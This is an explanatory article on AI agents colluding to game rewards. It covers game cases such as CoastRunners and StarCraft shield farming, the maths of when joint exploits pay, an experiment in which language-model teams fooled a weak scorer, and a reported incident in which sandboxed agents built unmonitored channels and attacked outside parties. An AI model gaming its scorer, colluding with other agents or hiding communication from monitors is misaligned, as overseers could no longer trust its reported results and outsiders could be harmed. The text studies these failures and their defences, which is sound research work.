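# Collusion between AI agents to game a reward

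## What it means for agents to game a reward together

Collusion to game a reward is a failure that can occur when several AI programs learn or work side by side. Each program has a score to raise, which stands in for something its designers want, and the programs find a way to raise their scores together without delivering it. Researchers have documented this behaviour well in single programs, where it is called reward hacking or specification gaming. The joint version has been documented less, and much of the evidence comes from games, which are easy to simulate and have clear scores and set roles for teammates and opponents. More recently, similar behaviour has appeared among agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

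### The vocabulary, with examples from games

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent as something that interacts with an environment in a series of steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and a single number called the reward, and it takes an action, such as a keystroke. The agent's policy sets the probability of each possible next action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess.

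Training typically starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. After each of many rounds of episodes, the training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions that came before high reward become more likely. Nobody explains the game to the agent. A chess agent might get +1 for a win and nothing for the moves that led up to it, so the procedure has to determine which moves deserve credit for the win. This problem is called credit assignment. It gets harder when several agents learn at once, because one agent's reward may result from another agent's actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, lists this difficulty among the obstacles to teamwork.

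Sometimes the real goal is so remote that an agent would never reach it by accident and so would never learn anything. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to get to the bottom of the dungeon, take an amulet and return to the surface. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, describes the usual remedy, which is to reward the agent with game score for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the levels. A reward for intermediate steps like these is called a shaping reward. It made NetHack learnable to some extent, but in a 2021 competition many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of heading for the amulet.

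A team reward gives every member of a team the same amount, regardless of who earned it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of two agents who win a prize as a team or not at all, as opposed to two agents who both want a prize that only one can have. Hide-and-seek suits team rewards, with one for the hiders when they stay out of sight and another for the seekers when they find them. Self-play is training in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. During 40 days of training, it discovered corner openings that human players had refined over a very long time, then dropped some of them in favour of its own.

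In many games, players, monsters and items also respawn, meaning they return after a delay once they have been killed or collected. Designers of rewards tend to overlook the consequences. For example, Dharna and colleagues point out that if an agent is rewarded for picking up items along a path, to encourage it to follow the path, and the items respawn, it can keep collecting the same ones without moving further along the path.

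### One agent: the boat in the lagoon

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would go along with finishing the race.

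The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track. Without needing to finish, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

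Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward given to the agent. According to OpenAI, however, the points came from the game's existing scoring rule, which the researchers used unchanged. That rule had worked well enough for human players, who know they are supposed to race even without points for doing so.

Krakovna and colleagues note that a shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives every situation in the game a value V, and each time the agent moves from one situation to another, it receives the new value minus the old one. Going from A to B and back again then earns (V(B) − V(A)) + (V(A) − V(B)), which is zero. The same holds for any longer route that ends where it began, leaving aside the discount that many training methods apply to later rewards. Under such a reward, the boat in CoastRunners would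 gain nothing by circling all day. The game's actual score rises when the boat hits a target and doesn't fall when the target returns, so the boat gains points on every lap.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) mentions agents in three Atari games (Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist) that behave like the boat, looping through the same stretch of play for a small repeated reward. Dharna and colleagues observe that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had contained no lagoon. An exploit therefore needs both a reward for the wrong behavior and an environment that lets the agent do it easily. Other agents are part of that environment, and they can make easy an exploit that a lone agent could not manage at all.

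### From reward gaming to collusion

Agents collude to game a reward when the exploit depends on how they act on or respond to one another, so that replacing one agent with another that behaves differently would stop the exploit from working for the others. Ten boats circling in ten separate lagoons would each be gaming a reward, but they would not be colluding, because no boat's exploit would depend on the other boats.

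"Collusion" has no settled definition. Strictly, it means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at somebody else's expense. The classic example is firms that jointly keep prices high. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) applies much the same definition to AI agents that coordinate in secret, against the rules the designer intended, and profit while others lose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses a broader definition, in which AI collusion is any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This includes cooperation between agents that have compatible goals from the start and no competitive pressure to overcome.

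*Colosseum* (2026) notes that research has tended to focus on markets and other competitive settings, and instead studies agents whose official task is to cooperate. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues also found that earlier work was confined to narrow settings. They offered a general formal definition of collusion for learning agents in games where the players have only partial information.

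For reward gaming, the broad sense of collusion is more useful, as long as it covers only agents whose actions depend on one another. Collusion then means reward gaming by two or more such agents. For example, a team might farm a bonus in an empty corner of the map instead of playing the game as its trainers wanted. The strict definition would not count this as collusion, because the team cheats no other player and hides nothing.

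What it means for agents to game a reward together depends largely on the relationship they are supposed to have. The simplest case is teammates with a shared reward. They are trained to cooperate, and they do, but on an exploit. In the combat game StarCraft II, teams learned to let enemy shields recover so that they could shoot them down again. The teammates had no conflict of interest, and they used the skills that would have won the battle to prolong it.

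Some designs rely on conflict between agents, either as opponents in a contest or with one testing or checking another, and agents undermine these designs when they help each other instead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that several approaches to making AI safe have this structure, including adversarial training, in which a system learns from attempts to make it fail. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* mentions an agent playing Pong, the table-tennis video game, that learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. That agent was gaming its own reward, but if a second learner with the same kind of reward controlled the other paddle, an endless rally would suit them both.

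In the remaining arrangement, the agents are neither teammates nor opponents. Each works on its own task and is graded separately, but they work together to game the scorer. Krakovna and colleagues compare reward gaming to a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. A class that worked out how the teacher marks and shared what it learned would be closer to this arrangement. The large real example is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in sealed-off computing environments used a flaw in software that installs other software to build communication channels that nobody had intended or was monitoring, and coordinated attacks on outside parties through them. An agent with its own grade has a much less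 obvious reason to help the others than a teammate does.

### Collusion without a plan

Agents can learn to collude without communicating, and their policies need not contain a plan or any representation of the other agent. Suppose that two agents sharing a team reward are still acting largely at random, and one happens to do A while the other does B, which together trigger a bonus. Training makes each agent slightly more likely to repeat its action. Because each agent's partner now does its part more often, the agent's own action earns the bonus more often, and the next update reinforces both actions further. After enough rounds, the agents do A and B reliably.

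*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says it is hard to speak of an intent to collude in simple programs, such as those that trade on financial markets. The law and economics of collusion have a category for cooperation without communication, which they call tacit. The definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* also allows for it, although it is not very clear what secrecy means when the agents don't communicate. Something still has to connect the agents' actions, but a common cause is enough, such as having gone through the same training.

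Petrol prices in Germany are the best-known example outside games. From 2017, many German filling stations adopted programs that set prices in response to competitors' prices and other data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 percent in non-monopoly markets. The direct evidence is the change in margins. It supports a fairly strong inference that the programs had learned to avoid competing, which they could have done without any agreement between them.

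Agents built on language models can write to one another, but they may often collude without stating an agreement. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, agents colluded without instructions to do so, and they put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. That figure cannot show whether the agents had a plan in any interesting sense, but somebody who looked only for an explicit agreement would have missed nearly all of the cases.

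### The feigned-death case

In a hypothetical team game, dead players respawn after a few seconds. The designer wants the team to recover quickly from losses, so they add a shaping reward that gives the whole team a bonus whenever a member respawns. But the bonus depends only on the respawn, so a member can step off a ledge with no enemy in sight, come back, and earn the team the same bonus as if they had died in a hard fight.

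If all the members faked their deaths at once, they would leave the field to their opponents, so they take turns, and the others hold the position while one is away. This is ordinary teamwork, which takes timing and some reliance on one another. As with the boat in the lagoon, the team ends where it began but with a bonus, having gone from full strength to one member down and back. A penalty for dying as large as the bonus for returning would remove the gain, much as a potential-based reward would have done for the boat. Without that penalty, the trick is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds what the team loses while a member is down.

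Nobody appears to have published an instance of trained agents doing this. The case is an illustration and is not evidence that this happens. The lack of reports is also only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because, as Dharna and colleagues say, researchers mostly share such stories informally and seldom publish them.

The closest documented case involves a single agent. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes a program trained to play the arcade game Qbert, in which enemies chase the player around a platform. The program learned to wait until an enemy was right beside it and then jump off the edge, so that the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn an extra one, and it repeated this cycle instead of completing the level. The deaths were real, but the agent's partner in them was an ordinary game enemy with no reward of its own. The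 StarCraft teams show several agents repeatedly exploiting something that grows back, but no published example seems to combine this with dying on purpose for points.

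## Why shared rewards make joint exploits pay

Whether a team earns more by faking deaths than by playing properly depends on the size of each reward, how long each takes to earn, and when the episode ends. Suppose a team earns 10 for finishing a level, which takes 100 steps, and 1 each time a dead member respawns. Faking a death and respawning takes 5 steps, during which the team makes no progress through the level. The episode ends when the team finishes the level or after 200 steps, whichever comes first.

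### The respawn calculation

A team that heads straight for the exit earns 10. A team that spends the whole episode faking deaths fakes 40 and earns 40. The two plans would earn the same reward if the bonus were 0.25, since 40 × 0.25 = 10.

A designer could easily set the bonus higher than that without noticing a problem. If honest play involves about three deaths per level, a bonus of 1 adds only 3 to the 10 for finishing, which looks modest. The mistake is to assume the number of deaths is fixed, when the team can cause as many as it has time for.

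Small bonuses are also less safe than the break-even figure suggests, because a team can combine the two plans. It can fake deaths for 100 steps and then finish the level in the remaining 100, which earns 20 + 10 = 30 with a bonus of 1. There is no penalty for the delay, so this beats finishing at once for any bonus above zero. The team does better by never finishing only when the bonus exceeds 0.5. Below that, it still completes every level, but late, so a designer who looked only at the completion rate would see no problem.

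Many training methods discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives after 100 steps is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, so finishing is worth about 3.7. The respawn bonuses, which arrive every 5 steps from step 5 to step 200, add up to about 16.8. Faking deaths therefore yields 4.6 times as much reward as finishing at once, compared with 4 times without discounting, because the bonuses start to arrive so early. Discounting does protect against very small bonuses, since the team does best to finish at once when each bonus is below about 0.19. Above about 0.30, it does best never to finish. In between, it gains most by faking deaths first and finishing at the last moment.

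| Plan, with a bonus of 1 | Total reward | Total with a discount of 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 10 | 3.7 |
| Fake deaths for 100 steps, then finish | 30 | 13.6 |
| Fake deaths for all 200 steps | 40 | 16.8 |

Part of the problem is that finishing the task ends the episode, so the agents stop earning bonuses. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023), trained agents responded to a similar incentive, although they were opponents rather than teammates. Two agents with short-range weapons earned a point for every step they stayed alive. In one version, the episode continued until both were dead, and they almost always attacked when they came within range of each other. They learned not to attack in a second version, where the episode ended as soon as only one was left, probably because a kill would have stopped the survivor from earning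 more points. However, the second version also penalised dead agents, so the ending rule was not the only difference.

### How much sharing an exploit needs

So far the bonus has gone to the whole team, so no member has had a reason to object. Many systems instead mix individual and team rewards. OpenAI did this in OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, with a setting called team spirit. If ρ is what an agent earns itself and ρ̄ is the average over its team, the agent's final reward is

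r = (1 − t)ρ + tρ̄

where t is the sharing weight. At t = 0 each agent keeps what it earns, and at t = 1 all five receive the average. (OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, which bears on collusion between teams.)

OpenAI ultimately wanted the agents to share rewards fully, because the aim was for the team to win. But early in training, an agent that receives a share of everybody's rewards has trouble telling what its own actions achieved. In tests of early training, agents with no sharing learned fastest at the very start, but agents with moderate sharing soon overtook them. In a second full training run, OpenAI raised the weight on shared rewards from 0.3 to 0.8 as the agents improved.

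To see what sharing does to an exploit, suppose that a downed player in a team of two now needs a teammate to revive it. The rescuer earns 1 and the downed agent loses c. The average is then (1 − c)/2, and the downed agent comes out ahead if

−c(1 − t) + t(1 − c)/2 > 0, which rearranges to t > 2c/(1 + c).

If going down costs 0.2, the agent that goes down profits only when the sharing weight t exceeds one third. The rescuer profits at any sharing weight as long as the cost c is below 1. Sharing moves some of the gain to the agent that would otherwise lose, which gives that agent a reason to take part. The total stays at 1 − c regardless of t. When c is more than 1, the pair loses overall, and no amount of sharing makes the exploit worthwhile for both.

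Bigger teams need more sharing, because the gain is also split with members who took no part in the exploit. With n members, the condition becomes t > nc/(1 + (n − 1)c). For a team of five with c = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.56. A training run that raised t from 0.3 to 0.8 would pass this threshold partway through, so an exploit that didn't benefit the downed agent early in training could start to benefit it once the agents were skilled enough to carry it out.

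Faking a death lowers c, and this matters more than the exact formula. An agent that dies in a real fight may lose its position, its equipment and the chance to score, while one that steps off a ledge in a quiet corner loses only a few steps. If that brings c down to 0.01, two agents need a sharing weight of only 0.02 and five need about 0.05, so almost any sharing is enough. However, faking does not avoid a fixed penalty for every death. OpenAI Five had such a penalty, which subtracted 1 from the dead hero's reward alone.

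Fanti also found some evidence that a team that shares rewards loses little when one member dies. In the first three of four two-against-two versions of the survival game, one member of each team often died early by standing outside the safe area, while its partner survived. Teammates shared their rewards completely, and one agent's death did not directly reduce the team's reward. Fanti concluded that the scheme tolerated "sloppy teammates". But the agents gained nothing from dying, and the teams' rewards had fallen from an earlier peak, so this was poor play and not an exploit. Fanti also suggested that the agents had spread out because they had learned that standing near others was dangerous.

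### Taking turns instead of sharing

Agents can gain from a joint exploit without sharing rewards if they swap roles. Suppose the sharing weight is 0 and the penalty for going down is 0.2. Agent A goes down, and B earns 1 for the rescue. Then B goes down and A earns 1. After two rounds each is 0.8 ahead, and they can repeat this until the episode ends. With a penalty of c, each agent gains 1 − c for every pair of rounds, so both come out ahead whenever the penalty is below 1.

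Taking turns is a more fragile arrangement. When the sharing weight is high enough, both agents gain from every round, and neither has to track what the other did before. With turn-taking, an agent that has just earned 1 for a rescue would do better in the short run to stay on its feet. It has a reason to go down only if its partner would otherwise stop going down too. Each agent's policy therefore has to respond to what the other did last, and its training has to give enough weight to later rewards. The second requirement is easy to meet here, because with a discount of 0.99 a reward five steps later keeps 95 percent of its value.

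A fixed end to the episode makes the arrangement harder to sustain. Whoever goes down in the last round gets nothing in return, so a perfectly rational agent would refuse. Its partner would then have no reason to go down in the round before, and the same argument applies all the way back to the first round. Agents that learn by trial and error do not reason backwards like this, but they might still learn to stop going down in the last round, then in the one before it, until the arrangement gradually breaks down.

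### How this differs from gaming a reward alone

Unlike an exploit that an agent can use alone, a joint exploit can fail for everyone because of one unreliable agent. If each of five agents does its part 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five do so only 77 percent of the time.

Agents that try to coordinate and fail can also end up with less than if they had not tried. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained pairs of agents on a small game in which the first agent chooses between two branches. The safe branch gives a reward of 9. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and they receive 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. The risky branch therefore offers at most one extra point, and is worth taking only if the agents match more than 95 percent of the time.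 A single agent controlling both actions could easily match them. The pairs, whose members learned separately, settled on matching in 72 percent of the runs and took the safe branch in the rest.

Matching was the intended behaviour in that game, but agents face the same obstacle when an exploit needs two of them. Anything that helps agents coordinate on winning should therefore also help them coordinate on an exploit.

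Unlike a lone agent gaming its own reward, a member of a team can lose by taking part in an exploit, even when the team's total reward rises. Training will push that member to stop unless the agents share rewards or take turns in the losing role.

Joint exploits should also be harder to find by chance. Suppose each exploring agent takes the necessary action 5 percent of the time. A lone agent succeeds once in 20 attempts. Two agents that explore independently both take the right action once in 400 attempts (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), and five agents all do so once in 3.2 million.

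Training involves so many attempts that two agents can find even an unlikely combination of actions by chance. If they have a 0.25 percent chance of hitting on it at each opportunity, and an episode offers 40 opportunities, they will do so at least once in nearly a tenth of their episodes. If each success makes both actions more likely, the agents then succeed more often as they learn. Once each agent takes its action 10 percent of the time, the two actions coincide in 1 percent of attempts, four times as often as at the start.

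Agents that train together often don't explore or learn independently. OpenAI Five was five copies of one neural network, and Fanti's agents also shared their networks' parameters. A shared network can use what it learns in one player's position in every other position, so a single network can learn both to go down and to revive a teammate. Trainers also make joint discoveries easier on purpose. OpenAI's early agents were too weak to beat Roshan, a powerful monster in Dota 2, and later ones had already learned to avoid it. OpenAI therefore randomised Roshan's health during training, so that the agents sometimes met a weak Roshan and could learn that attacking it earned reward. Such help would also make an unintended joint reward easier to find, if the environment contained one.

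Finally, when a team shares a reward, it is hard to tell which agent caused it. Training reinforces whatever each agent was doing just before the reward, even if that did not help. Someone investigating later can't tell from the record of rewards either, because every agent received the same amount. Replacing one agent at a time would show whose behaviour the exploit depends on. But if the exploit needs two agents, replacing either one stops it, so the test cannot divide responsibility between them. The test might also implicate an agent that seemed to be playing properly, such as the one that guards the position while its teammates take turns falling off a ledge.

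### Where collusion fits among multi-agent failures

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists five ways that several optimising systems can go wrong together. Each agent has a goal and a metric that imperfectly stands in for it, and the failures come from pursuing the metric around other agents. Collusion is not on the list. Manheim says the list concentrates on failures between two parties or among agents that are harmless individually, and leaves out coordinated manipulation of the system. Several entries still describe part of what happens when agents game a reward together.

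The closest case is accidental steering, in which the agents' combined actions push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In Manheim's simplest model, raising the metric serves the goal up to a threshold and harms it beyond that. No single agent can reach the threshold, but together the agents exceed it. Manheim's example is a fish population that collapses because groups in different regions each catch only the fish they can see. An exploit that requires several agents resembles this, especially when they learned it without a plan. But collusion, as defined here, requires the agents' actions to depend on one another, and accidental steering does not.

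Coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals clash, as when research groups spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done. This works against collusion, because teammates who obstruct each other can't keep an exploit going. Manheim argues more generally that these failure modes can stop collusion from being beneficial.

The remaining three involve an opponent and a victim:

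- Adversarial optimisation occurs when the opponent takes advantage of gaps in the victim's model of the world.
- Input spoofing and filtering means feeding the victim false evidence or hiding true evidence from it, as with fake reviews on a rating site.
- Goal co-option occurs when the opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses it to change the victim's reward, data or output.

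Input spoofing and goal co-option can apply to joint reward gaming if the scorer is treated as the victim and the team as its opponent. A feigned death is then a kind of spoofed input, because the respawn really happened but is false evidence that the team recovered from a setback. Goal co-option would apply only if the agents could alter the scoring itself, which the players in the respawn example cannot do. The comparison works better when the scorer is a trained model that can be fooled than when it is a fixed rule.

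### Removing the profit with potential-based shaping

The respawn exploit works because coming back pays and dying costs nothing. Potential-based shaping, which would have taken away the circling boat's gains, closes this gap. Devlin and Kudenko credit the method to Ng, Harada and Russell, who published it in 1999. With the discount included, the extra reward for moving from a state s to a state s′ is

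F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the value that the designer gives each state, called its potential, and γ is the discount that the agent's training already uses.

If the potential is the number of living teammates and there is no discount, the team gets −1 for a death and +1 for a respawn, which add up to zero. With a discount of 0.99, a team of four gets −1.03 for a death, +0.96 for a respawn, and small negative amounts for the steps in between. Over five steps that include a death and a respawn, the discounted total is −0.196, the same as if all four players had stayed alive and received −0.04 per step. The team therefore gains nothing by faking a death.

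The result holds generally because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, as they would on the boat's laps. Over an endless sequence of steps, only the negative of the starting state's potential remains. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's value by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. This is Ng and colleagues' guarantee for a single agent.

With several agents, there may be no single best policy, since what is best for one depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko therefore looked at Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the single-agent argument applies to the remaining agent, so its best response is the same with and without shaping. Since this is true of each agent, potential-based shaping neither creates nor removes Nash equilibria.

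Devlin and Kudenko tested this on the matching game. They gave one set of agents bonuses that were not potential-based, including 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch then brought 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, and a match brought 10 + 10 = 20. The agents learned to mismatch, although this was the worst outcome in the game itself. This was a joint exploit of a shaping reward, though one the researchers had planted. When the researchers instead encouraged mismatching through a badly chosen potential, no pair settled on it, because mismatching was still not an equilibrium.

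The same experiment showed that the guarantee does not cover which equilibrium the agents reach. The badly chosen potential led them to take the safe branch every time, while a well-chosen one raised the share that learned to match from 72 to 100 percent. Shaping changes what agents try early on, which can decide the outcome when several learn at once. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make an exploit worthwhile, but it can steer a team towards one that already was. If the respawn bonus is part of the game's own score, as the points for targets were in the boat race, adding a potential does not remove the exploit.

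The guarantee also depends on how the designer applies the method. Suppose the rescuer receives the +1 for each respawn and the downed agent receives the −1 for each death. The team gains nothing overall, which is the case c = 1 in the earlier formula, where neither sharing nor taking turns helps. But the rescuer still earns 1 per round, so it would gain from any teammate it could cause to die. To prevent this, each agent has to receive the whole difference in potential, for deaths as well as respawns. If the game stops after 200 steps and the designer has not set the final potential to zero, the potential of the last state is left over and can give the agents a reason to have everyone alive at that moment. They receive this leftover only once, whereas they could collect the original bonus repeatedly.

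Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, identified a further limitation of the existing proofs, which assume that a state's potential stays the same throughout. Those proofs don't cover cases where a designer adjusts the bonuses during training. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that how much the shaping helps agents learn depends on their initial estimates of what their actions are worth and on the task's own rewards.

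Researchers have tried the method in settings less artificial than a six-state game. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* applied it to RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, with rewards that encouraged players to keep a minimum distance from teammates or to take on particular roles. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack the method's guarantee. OpenAI based OpenAI Five's rewards loosely on potentials and acknowledged that the guarantees did not apply.

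One reason may be that designers often want to change which policy is best, which potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to do. A potential can help a team learn to recover quickly from losses, but only if quick recovery already helps it earn the underlying reward. A designer who wants to reward recovery for its own sake has to use another kind of shaping.

### Changing how the team divides its reward

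A designer can also change how the reward is split. Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* tests whether the split affects how much a team of language models games a weak scorer. The paper is unreviewed coursework by one Stanford student, and it is undated but cites work from April 2026. However, its question follows directly from the theory, and it reports enough detail to assess.

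Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, worked on programming problems in a group chat. Each had its own set of trainable weights on top of the shared model. Their instructions said that the chat was private, but a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read all of it along with the finished code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which was the team's reward. The smaller model never saw the tests that determined whether the code worked. Park ran those tests separately and did not use the results in training.

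Training consisted of 240 steps on a pool of 200 problems. The team made four attempts at a problem, and the training compared each attempt's score with the average of the four. Park then measured the gap between the scorer's grade and the true pass rate on 50 new problems. A gap of 0.25 means that the scorer overpaid by a quarter of the full mark on average. Park repeated everything with five random seeds and compared three ways of dividing the score:

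- Under the joint rule, every agent received the full team score, which gives them the same incentives as complete sharing.
- Under the counterfactual rule, each agent received the difference between the team's score and the score after the system had redrawn only that agent's contribution. Park calls this COMA, after an existing method for assigning credit.
- Under individual grading, the scorer also judged each agent's contribution separately, and each agent received its own grade.

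| Arrangement | True pass rate | Scorer's grade | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three agents, joint | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three agents, counterfactual | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Three agents, individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The figures after ± are standard errors across the five seeds. The gap is clearly smaller under the counterfactual rule than under the other two, and teams trained with that rule also wrote the most working code. The gap was the same under the joint rule and individual grading, which suggests that sharing a reward did not itself cause the gaming. The difference between a single agent and a team under the joint rule is within the noise, so the experiment doesn't show that teams game a scorer more than individuals do.

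Park's explanation is that the counterfactual rule ties each agent's reward to its real effect. But the rule measures each agent's effect on the scorer's grade, not on whether the code works, so an agent that fooled the scorer single-handedly would get full credit. Alternatively, the differences in score may have been small and pushed the agents less hard towards pleasing the scorer, which would fit the lower grades under this rule. Park didn't separate these explanations. Park also says that the effect grew with training, but between steps 120 and 240 the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under the counterfactual rule and from 0.31 to 0.25 under individual grading, so the difference between the two hardly changed.

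The scorer could be exploited because it often rewarded code that failed the tests. Across all the arrangements, it gave failing code an average of 0.61 and passing code 0.73. It gave failing code at least 0.5 on 40.5 percent of the problems, and passing code less than 0.5 on only 1.3 percent. One program that was supposed to count how often a piece of text occurs in another missed overlapping occurrences and still got 0.8. In another case, the scorer praised the team's discussion and peer review of code that had failed every test. Agents could therefore raise their reward with plausible code and a good-looking conversation, with little risk that correct code would get a low score.

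It is much less clear whether the agents did this together. Replacing one trained agent in a team with the untrained model hardly changed the scorer's grade, so no team relied on one member for its high grade. Park also trained a simple text classifier to predict from the chat alone whether an episode had a high or low gap, and labelled the result "collusion accuracy". The classifier was right 67 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but the highest figure came from the single agent, which had no other agent to collude with.

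## First-hand accounts of game-playing teams

The calculations so far show when a joint exploit would increase agents' reward, but not whether trained teams find one. Most of the evidence on that comes from researchers describing what their own agents did. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, collects 26 such anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the others come from interviews, papers and blog posts.

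First-hand accounts are usually reliable about what the agents did. How often agents behave that way is much harder to know, because people remember and submit the surprising runs and nobody counts the normal ones. The accounts are also weak evidence of how an exploit worked, because a researcher who notices one usually wants to remove it and carry on with the project, not replace the agents one at a time to see whose behaviour it depended on. One strength of the collection is that Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so nearly all of these agents misbehaved while the researchers were trying to do something else.

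### Letting enemy shields grow back

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a set of small battles in the game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a common test for teams of learning agents. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, while the game's built-in scripted AI controls the enemy army. All agents on the team receive the same reward. A battle ends when every unit on one side is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents.

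The aim is to win as often as possible, but by default the agents also earn a shaping reward for damaging and killing enemies. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the reward at each step, which amounts to

R = Σ ΔHealth(e) + 10 × (enemies killed) + 200 × (1 if the team has just won, otherwise 0)

where ΔHealth(e) is the health that enemy e has just lost. Mikayel Samvelyan, the first author of the 2019 paper, told Dharna and colleagues that damage to shields counted as well. Units of the game's Protoss race have shields on top of their health. As *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight imitation of SMAC, describes the rule, attackers have to bring a unit's shields down to zero before they can hurt the unit itself, and the shields grow back if it takes no damage for a while.

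According to Samvelyan, the agents learned to exploit the reward. When they could have eliminated Protoss enemies, they repeatedly let the enemies' shields recover and then damaged them again. Six of the 14 battles listed in the 2019 paper have Protoss enemies.

Suppose a team has just removed the shields of a Zealot, a Protoss foot soldier with 50 shield points and 100 health points. The team then waits for the shields to grow back and removes them again. How much it earns from this cycle depends on what happens to the reward while the shields recover.

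| If regrowth counts as | Shields recover | Team removes them again | Total for the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a loss | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| nothing | 0 | +50 | +50 |
| a gain | +50 | +50 | +100 |

Counting regrowth as a loss is close to potential-based shaping and would have given the agents no reason to wait. If the cycle raised the reward, as Samvelyan says, that can't have been the rule when the exploit occurred. The public code may at some point have counted regrowth as a gain. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, a listing of reported problems and proposed changes, includes a proposal titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". Another entry mentions a setting called "reward_only_positive". A programmer could introduce such a rule by accident, for example by dropping the minus sign to keep rewards from going negative.

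In one battle, three agents face five Zealots. Winning without any shield-farming cycles earns 1,000 points, with 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for the win. *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes how SMAC rewards are rescaled so that a team can earn at most 20 in a battle. Here, 50 original points become 1, so each cycle with one Zealot adds 1 or 2 points to a supposed maximum of 20. A score above 20 would reveal that a team had farmed shields, although a team could also do so and stay below 20.

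Later rewards also count for less, because Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step. Suppose that only one Zealot is left and its shields are down. Killing it at once earns 100 + 10 + 200 = 310. Letting its shields regrow and shooting them down again first earns 360 before discounting, if regrowth itself earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent shooting, waiting earns more after discounting only if the shields recover in fewer than 15 steps. If regrowth is also rewarded, the limit is about 30 steps.

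The limit is also higher for a team that has little chance of winning, since waiting doesn't delay the 200 for a win. If such a team can get 110 for killing one Zealot now or 160 for killing it after another cycle, waiting is better if it takes 37 steps or less, even when regrowth earns nothing. This suggests that weak teams have a stronger incentive to use the exploit than strong ones. Teams might therefore stop using it as they improve, but nobody seems to have tested that.

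Agents in SMAC do not always end up farming shields. The best learning method in the 2019 paper won more than 95 percent of its test battles in each of the easy scenarios. At least one of those scenarios has Protoss enemies, so the teams must have eventually killed their shielded opponents. The discount may have been enough to make them do so, or the researchers may already have fixed the reward.

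### Why the whole team has to hold its fire

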